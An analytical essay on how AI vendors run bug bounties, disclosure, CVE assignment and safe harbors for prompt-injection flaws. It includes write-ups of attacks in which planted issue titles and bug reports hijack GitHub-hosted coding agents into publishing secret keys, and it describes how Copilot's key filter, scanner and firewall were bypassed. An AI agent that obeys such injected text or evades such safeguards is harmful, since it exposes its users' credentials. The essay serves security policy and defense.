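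Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of its assistant, pays $250 to $30,000. The attack must work on the latest version, and Microsoft asks for the ID of the conversation in which it happened. A critical code-injection flaw earns $30,000 with a high-quality report and $10,000 with a poor one, while low-severity flaws earn nothing.

Microsoft's reward table has no row for prompt injection. The closest category is probably "inference manipulation", which pays up to $8,000. A researcher who shows that the injection discloses private information might earn up to $12,000 instead, and one who uses it to run code might earn $30,000. Microsoft pays only the highest amount for which a report qualifies, so researchers have a reason to keep working on an attack until it has a more serious effect.

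A program's scope, the list of products and flaws the vendor will pay for, also influences what researchers look for. Microsoft recently began paying for serious flaws outside its listed programs, under a policy called "In Scope By Default". According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, Microsoft then received more than 300 additional reports and paid over $800,000 for flaws that would not have qualified before. Some researchers would have reported these flaws for free, but the old limits had probably discouraged some useful research.

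Triage can go wrong when a flaw doesn't fit a category. For example, Anthropic at first closed the report on Claude's file-upload route as a model safety issue.

### The policies of 264 vendors

The broadest evidence on what vendors accept comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The study took 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research company, and looked for each one's rules on reporting flaws. It found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Another 21 (8%) had only a contact address, 16% had a published policy but paid nothing, and 40% ran a bug bounty.

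Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The table gives the number of policies that explicitly include or exclude some of the main kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
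| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 14 of the 264 vendors took a position on prompt injection, so the 10 to 4 split is weak evidence about the industry. The difference between the rows is more informative. Vendors readily accept a flaw described by its result, such as a stranger reading private data, but are less consistent about one described by the method that caused it. The theft of Ana's guest list fits both the first and fourth rows, so a researcher would do better to name the theft in the title of her report.

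Eight vendors excluded some AI flaws because the reports showed too little security impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five cited results that nobody could reproduce, four cited low risk, and two said no patch was possible. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That reason is fair, but it doesn't apply to an email that hijacks the recipient's assistant.

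Asking for impact and reproducibility helps a vendor sort reports, but the other reasons can exclude a flaw no matter how much harm it does. OpenAI said at the time that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly." Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* described abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", which meant Google should usually keep the feature and add protections against large-scale misuse. Piao and colleagues write that such statements suggest vendors are shipping products they acknowledge can never be fixed, at least not directly. That is a reasonable reading for the model itself, but a vendor can still close individual routes through which data leaks.

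The study sorts vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46) say how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage reports and explain what counts. Another 29 mostly just list products or types of flaw, and eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI reports to a separate channel that paid nothing.
- Silent vendors (115) have a way to report flaws but don't mention AI. Cursor was one of them, yet it had patched prompt injection flaws, so silence doesn't always mean refusal.
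- Restrictive vendors (103) are the 96 with no channel and seven that explicitly refuse reports about AI. Tripadvisor, for example, declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible.

Policies that mention AI were also more likely to include safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers (67%, compared with 18% of other policies).

Piao and colleagues found only 33 bounty programs with public information on rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for conventional flaws, nine usually paid more for AI flaws, and four paid less. No program's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional one. For most vendors, the lack of public information about whether they paid for AI flaws at all was a bigger problem than low rewards.

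The paper's counts are more reliable than its history of vendors' policy changes. It dates Asana's acceptance of prompt injection reports to 2020, two years before the attack had a name, so at least that date is probably wrong. The data ends in August 2025, and some of the largest vendors have since changed their rules.

### Rules at the largest companies

In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate Google program for AI flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for some of the reports OpenAI used to send to the unpaid channel (OpenAI, 2026). Both programs, like Microsoft's, now pay for some prompt injections.

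| Program | When an injection qualifies | Top reward | Notable exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, AI products | It causes a harmful action or leaks sensitive data | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Issues on Antigravity's known-issues list |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | It affects the security of someone other than the attacker | $30,000 | Publicly known flaws, and categories for which Microsoft is investigating "broad mitigations" |
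| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | It hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time, causing harm or leaking data | $7,500 at launch | Jailbreaks |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google had already paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws under its older abuse program. OODA Loop gives two of Google's examples of attacks that qualify under the new program. One is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. The other is an injection that summarizes someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, which is very close to what happened to Ana. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data from one of its main products.

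OpenAI's 50% rule lets triagers confirm an attack in a few tries, but it excludes attacks that would still be useful to a criminal. An attack that worked 10% of the time wouldn't qualify, even though a criminal who sent it to 1,000 users could expect to hijack about 100 of their agents.

Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, compares the $7,500 maximum with the $100,000 OpenAI offers for conventional security flaws. OpenAI may move a report from one program to the other, so its choice of program could affect a researcher's payment more than any improvement she makes to the attack. Google reduces this problem by having a single panel review all reports and pay the higher of the rewards available under its security and abuse rules.

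A strict reading of Microsoft's exclusion of categories under "broad mitigations" could cover all prompt injection, because every vendor is looking for a broad mitigation for it. Microsoft evidently doesn't read it that way, since it offered a bonus for prompt injection at a 2025 hacking event. But it reserves the right to decide what the exclusion covers, and researchers can't know its decision in advance.

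Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product with the EchoLeak flaw, had its own bounty program for a month in early 2026, open only to participants in another hacking event. Microsoft also excluded flaws in badly designed agents that users had built, and flaws it addressed by updating only the documentation. Under the documentation rule, a vendor that writes a warning avoids paying for both the repair and the reward. Anthropic responded similarly to OX Security when it changed the MCP documentation but not the code.

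Piao and colleagues described Anthropic as actively seeking reports on model safety. Anthropic has since accepted that flaws like Claude's upload route are in scope, but rejected the report about Claude Code's trust prompt. As of August 2025, Meta also encouraged AI reports, but it excluded results that "cannot consistently be reproduced" and paid less when an attack gave only limited internal access.

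Bounty decisions at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, are harder to predict. If a researcher found the 2025 flaw in Copilot's settings file today, GitHub might not pay for it. The flaw let an attacker bypass human approval, and GitHub says it wants reports of ways around real security controls. But the attack started when a user let Copilot read a malicious project, which GitHub now describes as the user's choice.

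### What a researcher can earn

Some secret attacks sell for far more than any bounty pays. Crowdfense, which buys them and resells them to governments, offered up to $7 million in 2024 for an attack that takes over an iPhone. A prompt injection is probably worth much less to such a buyer, because it may work only some of the time and the vendor can block it overnight on its own servers.

A criminal could still exploit a flaw directly. An attack that earned $20 from each of 5,000 victims would bring in $100,000, about 13 times OpenAI's $7,500 bounty. Most researchers would never consider this, so a bounty doesn't have to exceed what a criminal could make, but it does have to pay for their time.

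At $100 an hour, a $7,500 reward pays for 75 hours of work. If only one project in five earns that much and the rest earn nothing, a researcher who wants to average $100 an hour can spend only 15 hours on each. Many rewards are much smaller. When OpenAI started its first bounty in April 2023, Fortune (2023) found that most rewards were between $200 and $300. Vendors have since paid $100 and $500 for hijacking AI agents on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.

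In the latest year reported, Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers, or about $36,000 each. The year before, it paid $17 million to 344 people, or about $49,000 each. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports over $17 million for more than 700 researchers, or about $24,000 each. These figures cover all kinds of flaws. A few very successful people raise the averages, so a typical researcher earns less.

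Companies that sell AI security, such as PromptArmor and LayerX, may gain more from the publicity of a striking demonstration than from a bounty. This may be one reason such companies found so many of the known flaws in agents. It also means that a modest bounty won't necessarily persuade them to keep a flaw quiet while the vendor fixes it.

### Too many reports

In 2026, several large bounty programs received more reports than their staff could check. AI systems can write a plausible report in minutes, whether or not the flaw exists. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed the project's bounty early that year after receiving dozens of reports that showed no concrete vulnerability.

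In July, GitHub (2026) split its program in two. Anyone can still submit to the public part, but the best rewards go to invited researchers.

| Severity | Public program | Invited researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The Hacker News calculates in *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) that public rewards fell by at least half at every level. A researcher can earn an invitation to the VIP tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers without a good record on HackerOne may initially submit up to four reports. That is enough for someone with a real discovery, but a newcomer who finds a critical flaw now gets a third of what an invited researcher would.

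In August, Apple capped the number of reports a researcher can have open (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). Google went further and, from October 1, stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in early 2027. The freeze doesn't apply to Google's bounty for AI products.

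Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than quadrupled on average in November. A critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for a good report and a good track record. OpenAI will also run short campaigns that pay extra for testing newly launched features. These campaigns may be the most useful change for reducing the lag between release and outside testing, because they attract testers in the first weeks, when a new agent has had the least outside scrutiny.

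GitHub and OpenAI both now pay more to people who have already proved themselves, in an attempt to solve the same problem. But OpenAI's larger rewards also give people more reason to send careless reports.

Suppose an AI system writes a report for $1, and one in 200 such reports earns $2,000. The sender earns an average of $10 per report, for a profit of $9. If the vendor spends $150 of staff time checking each report, it spends $30,000 to find one real flaw, plus the $2,000 reward. This time the vendor bears a cost that someone else creates. A limit of four reports makes the sender choose which ones to submit.

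The flood also delays the good reports. Suppose a team can check 400 reports a month. It used to receive 300, of which 60 described real flaws, and it read them all. Now it receives 900, of which 90 describe real flaws. Reading them in order of arrival, it confirms only about 40 real flaws a month, down from 60, although researchers are finding more. After six months, 3,000 reports are waiting, and a new one waits seven and a half months before anyone opens it. That wait adds to the exposure window even if the repair takes an afternoon.

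The companies that complain about bad reports are also the ones cutting rewards or closing programs, and Google gave no figures. Still, several separate programs have described the same problem. Microsoft also received notably more submissions in the second half of its program year, but it paid a record total in bounties, so some of the additional reports must have described real flaws.

Vendors can also use AI to check reports, and OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to reproduce flaws and test fixes. Automated checking should work well for many prompt injections, because a computer can rerun an attack 100 times and count the successes. But faster triage only moves the backlog to the repair stage. If the team confirms all 90 real flaws and the engineers can repair 50 a month, 40 are left over, and somebody has to decide which ones can wait. *AI-found bugs are expected to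 rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes a plan for handling flaws that AI finds in other people's software, in which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Such a plan can put the work in order, but the maintainers still need time to do it.

An injection that works 60% of the time and has no obvious fix may get low priority in such a queue, because engineers can show more progress in a week by fixing conventional bugs with known repairs.

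### Should vendors pay for every variant?

The best argument for excluding prompt injection is that the supply of possible injections is practically endless. The attack tool PISmith produced 7,132 of them, and paying for each at GitHub's new public rate of $2,000 for a medium flaw would cost more than $14 million. The vendor would learn little, because the injections reword the same few tricks, and it would have fewer engineers free to work on flaws they could remove.

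This argument applies to new wordings of an attack but not to new routes for sending data out. When an attack sends data out through an image, a file upload or an approved website, the vendor learns which part of its product it can change. A program can pay once for each new route and nothing for another wording that exploits it. Google and OpenAI partly do this by requiring real harm, because researchers must then show what a hijacked agent can reach.

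Antigravity's known-issues list didn't make this distinction, so a researcher who found a new way to steal passwords through prompt injection could expect no reward. Researchers have little reason to delay publishing when a vendor won't pay for a report and says it already knows about the problem. PromptArmor published without waiting, though it might have done so anyway.

Excluding known issues is fair when it stops a vendor from paying twice for the same information, but it also lets the vendor list a problem and leave it unfixed. Even a normal bounty puts only limited pressure on a vendor to fix a flaw, because it usually pays only the first person to report it. After that, the vendor pays no more rewards for the flaw, even if it stays open.

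A vendor can also limit its spending with a fixed prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that got the model to answer five dangerous biology questions. So OpenAI will pay for jailbreaks, which it otherwise excludes, when it can choose the participants and cap the cost. A similar prize for the first injection to get past all of an agent's defenses would reward serious testing without requiring the vendor to pay for thousands of variants. However, the biology program required participants to keep their findings secret. That makes sense for biological weapons, but the same rule for an email assistant would prevent customers from learning about a weakness in it.

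Known-issues lists could also have a time limit. Google could have excluded Antigravity's listed flaws for 90 days and then started paying for new ways to exploit them. It would have had time to work on repairs without buying reports it didn't need, but after 90 days each unrepaired flaw would have cost it money.

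## How AI flaws are reported, numbered and made public

A 90-day limit on known-issues lists would resemble the deadline that security researchers set for vendors. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it once the vendor has a fix or the deadline passes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the usual deadline after it started in 2014. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days. By Project Zero's count, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018.

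A published flaw usually gets a CVE number and a record that lists the product and affected versions. Large companies run scanners that compare their installed software with these records. A bank with thousands of programs can't follow every researcher's blog, but its scanner can flag a vulnerable version soon after the record appears. A flaw can get a CVE number before a patch exists, so customers can at least decide whether to keep using the product.

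### How a deadline changes the vendor's choice

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled how long a vendor should have before a flaw becomes public. The vendor picks a patch date *τ*, knowing that publication will come at time *T*, and tries to minimize

*C*(*τ*) + *sL*(*τ*, *T*)

*C* is the cost of the repair, which is higher if the engineers have to rush. *L* is the customers' loss, and *s* is the share of it that the vendor bears. Customers can lose money even while the flaw is secret, because a criminal may find it independently, but they lose more once it is public. A vendor that bears only part of their loss usually patches later than is best for society.

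In a hypothetical example, a repair that takes *τ* days costs $3.6 million divided by *τ*, so a 30-day repair costs $120,000 and a 90-day repair costs $40,000. Until the patch arrives, customers lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $40,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears 10% of these losses.

| Flaw becomes public | Vendor patches | Repair cost | Customers' loss | Total cost to society |
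| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Day 190 | $19,000 | $190,000 | $209,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Day 7 | Day 30 | $120,000 | $927,000 | $1,047,000 |

While the flaw is secret, each day of delay costs the vendor only $100 in customer losses, so the vendor is slow to fix it. After publication, each day of delay costs $4,000, which is enough to make the vendor meet any deadline of 30 days or more. A seven-day deadline backfires because the vendor would rather miss it than pay for such a fast repair, and criminals then have 23 days to exploit the public flaw.

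In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that publishing a flaw made the vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, raising a vendor's daily chance of patching from 1% to 2.5% would cut the median wait from 69 days to 27. The data covers conventional software from the early 2000s, and the published flaws were not chosen at random, so differences between the flaws may explain some of the effect.

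Anthropic sets deadlines of this kind for outside maintainers when its models find flaws in their software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, if a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator and to publish when the deadline passes. If there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, the target for publication drops to seven days.

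### Does finding more flaws help?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), network security expert Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding flaws prevents harm. He argued that it does if criminals would otherwise have found the same flaw, or if there are so few flaws that each discovery noticeably reduces the number left. Public vulnerability records gave no clear sign that the number was shrinking. Publishing a flaw also helps criminals attack anyone who is slow to install the patch.

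*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found that researchers reported flaws in the original code of OpenBSD, an operating system, at a declining rate over seven and a half years. But OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful about security, so the result may not apply to a coding agent that its vendor built in ten days.

AI strengthens both sides of this argument. *Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI finds flaws far faster than companies can patch them, and a longer list of unpatched flaws doesn't protect anyone by itself. However, criminals can also use AI to search, so they are now more likely to find whatever a researcher finds. Leaving a flaw undiscovered is therefore riskier than it was in 2005.

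For prompt injection, the answer depends on whether the researcher finds a new wording or a way for the assistant to send data out. Attackers can reword an injection almost endlessly, but Ana's assistant has only so many ways to send a file to a stranger, and closing one leaves fewer.

### A deadline with no patch

If the flaw in the invented example could not be patched, publishing it on day 90 would raise customers' losses from $1,000 to $40,000 a day indefinitely, unless they could protect themselves, for instance by turning off the agent's web tool. Publication would reduce the total loss only if more than 97.5% of customers did so.

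But the example assumes that secrecy works well. Prompt injection has been publicly known since 2022, and a criminal can subscribe to an agent and experiment with it. If criminals were already causing losses of $20,000 a day without the researcher's help, publication would reduce the loss as long as more than half of customers protected themselves.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related conclusion by modeling a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. In that model, disclosure means releasing an update, which also reveals the flaw. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. That condition seems likely to hold for most AI agents.

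Arora, Telang and Xu also consider users who can protect themselves without a patch. Such users are a reason to publish sooner, although doing so can leave users who can't protect themselves worse off. If Ana's employer has an administrator who reads security advisories, the administrator can restrict the assistant within an hour, but Ana's guests can't do anything about the flaw.

A deadline can still be useful for a flaw in an agent, but the vendor and the researcher have to agree on what should happen by then. In 90 days, a vendor can close an attack route, remove a permission or tell customers what to turn off, but it can't make the model immune to prompt injection.

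### Three agents on GitHub

GitHub Actions runs jobs automatically when something happens in a software project, such as a stranger proposing a change or reporting a bug. Many projects use it to run an AI agent that reviews the change or answers the report. The agent often has access to the project's secret keys, and it reads text that anyone on the internet can write.

The security researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three such agents and published the results on April 15, 2026. All the attacks in Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) take place inside GitHub, so the attacker doesn't need a server to collect the stolen keys.

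Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review agent checks proposed code changes for security problems. The title of each change went straight into the model's input, and the agent could run commands on a machine that held the project's keys. Guan wrote a title that made the agent post the keys publicly, labeled as a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action read a malicious bug report and published its own key in a reply.

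GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack. Someone on the project had to assign it a bug report first, and the attacker's instructions were in a part of the report that GitHub doesn't display. GitHub had also added three defenses around the model: a filter that hid keys from the commands the agent ran, a scanner that looked for keys in anything the agent was about to publish, and a firewall that limited where it could connect. Guan got past all three. The filter didn't protect every program on the machine, the scanner recognized keys only in their usual form, and the firewall allowed connections to GitHub, where the agent published the keys. Claude's file-upload route had a similar weakness to the firewall's, in that the approved address belonged to Anthropic.

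The dates below come from VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*.

| Vendor | Report handled | Reward | What the vendor did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | October to November 2025 | $100 | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Google | October to November 2025 | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
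| GitHub | February to March 2026 | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes Google's reward as undisclosed, but Guan gives the amount. According to the article, Anthropic first rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, already "critical", and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens. After Guan confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the rating to 9.4 and paid the $100. Anthropic also said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

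GitHub first closed Guan's report, calling it a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then examined Copilot's code and found the list of keys that the filter was supposed to hide, which proved that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid, but described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

None of these responses removed the cause. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that the attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle with different text, but had not attempted a full bypass after the change. Google kept its agent's tools the same and gave it more instructions about how to behave.

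Anthropic could have done much more with little effort. A code-review agent has to read code, but it doesn't need to run arbitrary commands in an environment that holds the project's keys. Guan recommends giving each agent a short list of permitted tools, because a vendor that blocks dangerous commands one at a time will probably miss some.

### Who wasn't told

As of mid-April 2026, none of the three vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE. Guan told The Register that some users were certainly running a vulnerable version and that without an advisory "those users may never know they are vulnerable – or under attack."

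Many of these users were probably among the more careful. GitHub advises projects to pin each action they use to an exact version, so that an attacker who takes over the action can't send them a malicious update. But a project that pinned Claude Code Security Review before Anthropic's change would not receive that change either. Its scanner had no CVE to look for, and a note in Anthropic's documentation wouldn't reach someone who had set up the tool months before.

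With an advisory, project owners would also have known to check their logs for stolen keys and replace them. GitHub Actions by default withholds keys from changes that come from an outsider's copy of the project, so not every project was at risk. Some projects override that default, and their owners had the most reason to want a warning.

Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's own service, so its users had nothing to update. But if GitHub had told them about the attack, they could have stopped assigning strangers' bug reports to it or checked the hidden parts of those reports more carefully.

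Google later published a CVE for Gemini CLI, but for a different flaw. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how a malicious settings file could run commands before the agent's sandbox started. INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as 10.0 on the newest version of the rating scale and 7.8 on an older one. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the official record, credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Devansh Batham, not Guan. Guan's own findings seem to have received no CVE or advisory.

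Google responded to this flaw much faster. Deeba writes in *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* that the security firm Pillar reported an attack on April 16, the day after Guan's post, and that Google had released an advisory and patches by April 24. VPNCentral's *Google fixes critical Gemini CLI flaw* says the advisory listed no CVE at the time. The entry in Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) shows that Google Cloud assigned the CVE number itself and published it on June 24. In the 61 days between April 24 and June 24, a scanner that relied on CVE numbers would have missed a flaw with the highest possible severity rating.

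The patched versions also limit which commands the agent can run, so a project that updates because of this CVE may get some protection against Guan's attack, even if its owners have never heard of the attack.

### Is an injection a vulnerability?

Anthropic and GitHub both accepted that Guan's attacks worked, but neither treated them as ordinary vulnerabilities. Security researchers disagree about this too.

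In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker argues that prompt injection is usually only how an attack arrives, and estimates that in about 95% of cases the real flaw is what the product lets the model do afterwards. For example, a malicious email could make an assistant leak a summary through an image, a reply or a web request. Each leak would need a different fix, so the vendor would have to stop loading untrusted images, ask before sending email, or restrict web addresses. Thacker complains that companies reject such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, and advises researchers to name the leak in the report's title instead.

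The other 5% are products where a wrong answer from the model is the harm. If an agent reads security logs and decides which events deserve an alert, an intruder can write text into the logs that makes the agent ignore the intrusion. Taking away the agent's tools wouldn't help, because the harm comes from its decision not to send an alert. In such cases Thacker would call the injection itself a vulnerability.

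Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, objects to the way vendors ask for reports. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog, mbgsec, argues that a vendor that blocks one injection and calls the problem fixed gives its customers a false sense of security, because somebody will often find another the same day. Bargury would treat injections like malware. Researchers share each new virus so that everyone can prepare, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft and waiting for a fix. He would still use coordinated disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture.

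Sharing an injection helps defenders less than sharing a virus does. Antivirus companies can block the exact file, but attackers can reword an injection. Sharing it may also give a criminal a working attack on a product whose exit route is still open. Public demonstrations help customers understand what an agent can do to them, but they can usually leave out the exact text, as Rehberger's post on the Claude upload flaw did.

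Thacker and Bargury agree on how to handle most cases. Both would want a report on Claude Code Security Review to focus on the agent's access to commands and keys. Anthropic could have fixed that, so a private report with a deadline, followed by a public advisory, made sense. Instead, after the private report, Anthropic paid for the finding but told its users almost nothing for five months, which neither argument supports.

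One reasonable argument for Anthropic's silence is that if it had published a CVE listing the new version as fixed, scanners would have marked that version as safe even though a reworded attack might still work. But Anthropic could have described the change in the CVE as a mitigation and recommended limiting the agent's tools.

### What the CVE rules require

The CVE Program lets several hundred organizations assign CVE numbers to security flaws. Many are vendors, including Google and GitHub, and they normally decide first whether a flaw in their own products gets a number. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to a higher authority in the program, but appealing takes effort and earns no bounty.

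The CVE program rewrote its rules in 2024. An organization that assigns CVE numbers may not refuse one just because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. It should publish and number a vulnerability that could cause significant harm, or one that requires people other than the vendor to take action or assess their risk. The organization judges whether something is a vulnerability, and disputes about prompt injection usually start with that judgment.

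By these criteria, there was a strong case for giving the flaw in Claude Code Security Review a CVE. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, and users on older versions had to act. Anthropic wouldn't have needed the authority to assign CVE numbers itself, because anyone who maintains a public project on GitHub can request one through GitHub.

Hosted services used to be a harder case because customers have nothing to install when the vendor repairs its own servers. The rules now allow CVEs for them, with a label showing that the product is only available as a hosted service. In 2024, Microsoft and Google Cloud both said they would assign CVEs to critical flaws in their cloud services even when customers didn't need to do anything. EchoLeak got a CVE under this policy, although Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. For a less severe flaw in a hosted agent, it is mostly up to the vendor whether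 to assign a CVE.

Vendors have assigned CVEs to other flaws that attackers reach through injection. Willison lists the one in GitHub Copilot's settings file, and The Next Web mentions three in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. An engineer could identify and change the particular permission involved in the Copilot flaw. Vendors seem more willing to assign a CVE when they can describe a flaw as a mistake in conventional software, but Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review also depended on permissions Anthropic could have changed.

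The CVE format is an imperfect fit for AI agents. A CVE record lists affected versions, but a vendor can replace the model behind a hosted agent without changing the version number that customers see. A prompt injection that worked 30% of the time one day may work 2% of the time the next, and a scanner can't detect the change.

### Reports from outsiders

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader way to report AI flaws. Outsiders would use a standard form and describe the system and its behavior in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the flaw. AI companies would accept reports about more than conventional security and protect people who follow the rules. A coordination center would send each report to every company affected by the flaw.

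A standard form would help with some disputes over reports like Guan's. GitHub said it couldn't reproduce the Copilot attack, and a form that recorded the number of attempts and successes would make such a disagreement easier to settle. The form wouldn't have changed Anthropic's decision, because Anthropic understood the attack.

Companies have adopted parts of this. Several large vendors now pay for reports of some AI flaws they used to exclude, but each sets its own scope and uses its own reporting form. Anthropic has also hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure, according to SecurityWeek. Her appointment could help with cases like Guan's, but it is too recent to judge.

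### Safe harbors

Researchers who test an agent may break its terms of service, which often forbid bypassing safeguards or reverse-engineering the software. Guan had to examine Copilot's code to prove that GitHub's filter had failed. Without a safe harbor, researchers have to trust that the vendor won't sue them or close their accounts.

In the US, the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people with hacking for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it's less clear that it covers someone who tests whether a model gives biased or dangerous answers. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies should promise not to sue researchers and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a researcher can't study a hosted agent without an account.

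OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to take legal action over security research that follows their policies. But the company usually decides whether a researcher followed them, and the protection may not cover work outside the policy's scope. Piao and colleagues found that policies that don't mention AI, which are the majority, seldom include a safe harbor.

In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorized, to take no legal action over the testing and to waive terms of service that would forbid it. The promise covers only systems the company controls. Someone who tests an agent that is built on Anthropic's model, runs on GitHub's servers and connects to a third company's MCP server might need a promise from all three companies.

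### One attack, several vendors

Guan first found the attack in Anthropic's agent and then, with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, tried it on the others. Each vendor got a separate report, GitHub's about four months after Anthropic's. The developers of other agents with the same weakness learned about it only when Guan published.

CERT/CC already coordinates the disclosure of flaws that affect several vendors, including flaws in AI. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreak techniques that worked on models from several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Its members share that information privately, so the agreement does little for customers or for small developers that aren't members.

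Anthropic's disclosure policy has a sensible rule for flaws the company finds in other people's software. If a finding reflects a pattern across many projects, Anthropic aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information they need before the finding becomes public. Guan's attack was such a pattern, but the policy didn't apply because an outsider found it in Anthropic's own product.

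Wider notice might have helped Cline's users, because Cline's bug-sorting agent had a very similar flaw. The attack on Cline came in February 2026, about three months after Anthropic paid Guan. Cline's maintainers had ignored Adnan Khan's warnings, so they might have missed a public advisory too. But other projects with the same setup had received no warnings, and an advisory in November could have reached them before the attack.

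## Liability, regulation and insurance

A vendor that had to pay for all the damage its hijacked agents caused would have a strong reason to fix them. In the United States, software makers have mostly avoided paying for the harm caused by their insecure products. Their contracts limit what they owe to customers, and a legal rule stops many other victims from suing over purely financial losses.

### Contracts, caps and the economic loss rule

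When Ana signed up for her assistant, she accepted its terms of use. Such terms usually provide the software "as is", which means the vendor promises nothing about its quality, and they cap what the vendor owes if something goes wrong. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's limit was the greater of $100 and the previous six months' payments. For someone who pays $20 a month, those caps come to $240 and $120. A bank that wants 50,000 seats can negotiate a higher cap.

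Ana's guests never accepted any terms, so no cap applies to them. But they have no contract with the vendor, so they would have to sue in tort, the law of wrongful harm. In most US states, the economic loss rule blocks many tort claims for financial losses that don't involve injury or property damage. The rule exists to stop one mistake from producing endless lawsuits, such as when a ship blocks a harbor and every business in town might lose some trade. It also protects software makers, because insecure software usually costs people money or privacy without damaging their property.

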